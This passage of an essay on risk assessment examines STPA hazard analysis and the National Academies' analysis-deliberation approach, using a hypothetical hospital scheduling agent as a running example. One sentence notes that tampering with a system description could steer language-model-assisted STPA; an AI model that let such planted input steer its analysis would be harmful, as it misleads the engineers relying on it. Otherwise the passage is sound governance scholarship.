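First, stakeholders say which losses they find unacceptable. At the hospital, they might name harm to patients, leaks of medical records and loss of income. The analysts then work out which states of the system could lead to those losses. STPA calls these states hazards, a narrower use of the word than the usual "potential source of harm". One hazard might be that the schedule leaves an urgent patient without an appointment for more than two weeks. The analysts invert this hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the schedule must give every urgent patient an appointment within two weeks. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with no more than seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to see in a long list.

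Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The managers set the agent's targets, the agent changes the schedule, and attendance records and complaints come back to the managers.

In the third step, they ask how each action in the diagram could cause a hazard. The following table applies the four possibilities to the agent's job of keeping some slots free for urgent patients.

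| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't do it | It fills the whole week with routine check-ups |
| The agent does it, and this causes a hazard | It reserves slots with a doctor who can't treat the urgent cases, and staff assume that those patients have a place |
| The agent does it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It starts reserving slots only after it has filled most of them |
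| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | It releases the slots at noon, although most urgent referrals arrive in the afternoon |

Finally, the analysts look for reasons each of these could happen. The agent might release the slots at noon because the hospital's computers import referrals only overnight, so the agent has no record yet of that day's urgent patients. A checklist with the heading "lack of robustness" might not lead anyone to this problem, since the agent, the import program and the referring doctors have all done their jobs.

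### How much STPA finds, and whose losses count

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older engineering methods, such as fault trees, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at a lower cost. But Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, and for some of these comparisons their handbook cites talks at workshops devoted to the method.

There is less evidence for AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, meaning the workshops and internal discussions that leading AI companies describe in their safety policies. A checklist might also have caught more than these workshops do. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, finds that the method can detect sources of harm in both the development and the use of a system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking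 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to analyse eight hazards. These studies show that people can apply STPA to AI, but nobody seems to have given one team STPA and another a checklist, with the same AI system and the same number of hours, and counted what each team found.

The effort can be modest for a large organisation. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. A hospital buying one piece of software would find it harder to spare two engineers.

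STPA's main weakness is that its results depend on the losses people name at the start. Leveson and Thomas allow any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, but they say that management, regulations or customers may define the losses. In Mylius's example, all six losses fall on the AI company, including losses of intellectual property, reputation and money. He notes that a full analysis could include losses to others, such as harm to national security. Kunreuther's scheme for rare disasters has a similar problem, because he sets the goals before he identifies the interested parties, which leaves open whose goals they are.

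If the hospital's managers named only medical harm, leaks and lost income, the analysts could follow every step correctly and never ask who was waiting longest. STPA lets them add hazards later, but every hazard has to lead to one of the named losses, so the analysis leaves out any harm that nobody yet cares about. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA for AI ethics, gives loss of fairness as an example of a loss. A hospital that borrowed this entry from the paper's list would have a reason to look for the double-booking.

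The analysts also decide what counts as part of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) observes that engineers who use language models to help with STPA examine an aircraft or an infusion pump but not the software they use for the analysis. The paper applies STPA to such tools and finds further hazards. For example, somebody could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of a system.

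If people have to name unacceptable losses before they can list anything else, the temporal version of the thesis is wrong about value judgements. It is more plausible for judgements of likelihood. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random as worn metal parts do, so analysts can't assign meaningful probabilities to their failures. An STPA team therefore judges what matters, then lists what could go wrong, and may never estimate how likely it is. The logical version still holds, because the team can't decide whether releasing slots at noon is dangerous until someone has described it. Even a loss such as "harm to patients" is a short description.

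### Going back and forth

*Understanding Risk* proposed a different approach that combines analysis with deliberation. Analysis means answering factual questions by systematic methods. Deliberation means that officials, experts and the people affected discuss a problem, reflect on it and try to persuade each other. The National Academies committee pointed out that scientists already deliberate when they review each other's papers. It wanted analysis and deliberation to inform each other from the moment people start to define the problem.

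California's campaign against the Mediterranean fruit fly shows why the definition matters. In the early 1990s, the state sprayed the insecticide malathion wherever the flies appeared, and analysts argued about how much of it would reach residents who ignored warnings to stay indoors. According to the National Academies, some critics said the flies were no longer new arrivals but permanently established in the state. If so, spraying could not eradicate them, and the state should have been comparing it with biological pest control, which would expose nobody to malathion. Analysts could not have found this option by studying residents' exposure to the spray.

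Local people can also identify risks that outsiders would miss. Chester, a city of about 40,000 people in Pennsylvania, already had two oil refineries and a rubbish incinerator when a company proposed a plant to clean contaminated soil. The state planned to estimate how much the new plant would add to residents' health risks. Residents objected that they already bore more than their share of pollution, and the regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study all the sources together. Its study could account for interactions between the pollutants and for residents whose health was already poor.

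At the hospital, the managers might invite clerks, doctors, patients and a security engineer to a meeting before deciding to buy the agent. A clerk says that many patients miss appointments because their letters arrive late. Analysts check the records and find that late letters explain half of the empty slots. The group adds text reminders to the options. A patient who reads little English then asks what the messages will look like, which gives the analysts another scenario to examine. Late letters aren't mentioned in the MIT subdomains, and nobody would have named them as an unacceptable loss.

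People who work this way can also act before they know everything. In 1992 and 1993, American regulators negotiated with interested groups over limits on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The negotiators found that they knew too little about the quality of untreated water to set a firm limit. They proposed a provisional one and a rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and planned to reconsider the limit within a few years. A hospital could similarly let the agent handle one clinic for three months, have a clerk approve each change, and record every mistake.

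The obvious drawback is the time this takes. The Florida Power Corporation and its advisers went through five rounds of analysis and discussion to choose a site for a power station, which is reasonable for a project of that size but excessive for scheduling software. The committee expected extensive efforts to be worthwhile only occasionally and accepted standard procedures for repeated decisions. One hospital could hold the full discussion, and others buying the same agent could start from its results.

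It is also hard to show that the method works. The National Academies committee admitted that many of its examples had never been carefully evaluated, and that there was no clear definition of success. Bradbury (1998), in *Expanding the Rationale for Analysis and Deliberation*, agreed with a critic that the report had not fully explained how involving citizens makes the science better. The fruit fly and Chester cases suggest that outsiders can improve it by correcting the question. But these are selected cases, and a committee could also have looked for unproductive meetings.

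A more serious danger is that powerful participants can keep reopening the list. The company selling the agent can pay someone to attend every meeting, while the patients' representative has a job and can attend only two. At the fourth meeting, the company suggests merging "longer waits for poorer patients" with "scheduling errors", and nobody there objects. The successive drafts of the EU's Code gave participants similar opportunities, though the change to discrimination doesn't by itself show that anyone abused them.

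The Red Book's precautions would help here. The hospital could publish the list after each meeting and require a written reason for every deletion or merger. Reviewers with no stake in the outcome could check the reasons. The 1983 committee wanted to exclude people from a review if they or their employers had a substantial interest in the substance. The 1996 committee still considered the distinction between assessment and management useful for protecting scientists from political pressure. It objected only to a rigid separation, and noted that the Red Book had already recognised the limits of such a separation. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) placed the Red Book's concepts within a broader decision-making framework.

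Alternating between listing and judging is incompatible with the strict temporal version of the thesis, because participants start judging before they finish the list. It is compatible with the logical version, because they still describe each new scenario before they judge it. Postponing judgement can also favour one side. In East Liverpool, Ohio, the authorities put off the final risk analysis of a waste incinerator until after test burns. Some residents feared that by then the owners would have invested so much that the government could no longer refuse permission.

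The 1996 committee also kept part of the institutional version. It wanted specialists to supply knowledge and the participants in a decision to make the value judgements, but it gave both groups a say in what to analyse. If the hospital publishes a dated list before each meeting, it also restores a little of the temporal version, because everybody judges the same list that day and can change it before the next meeting.
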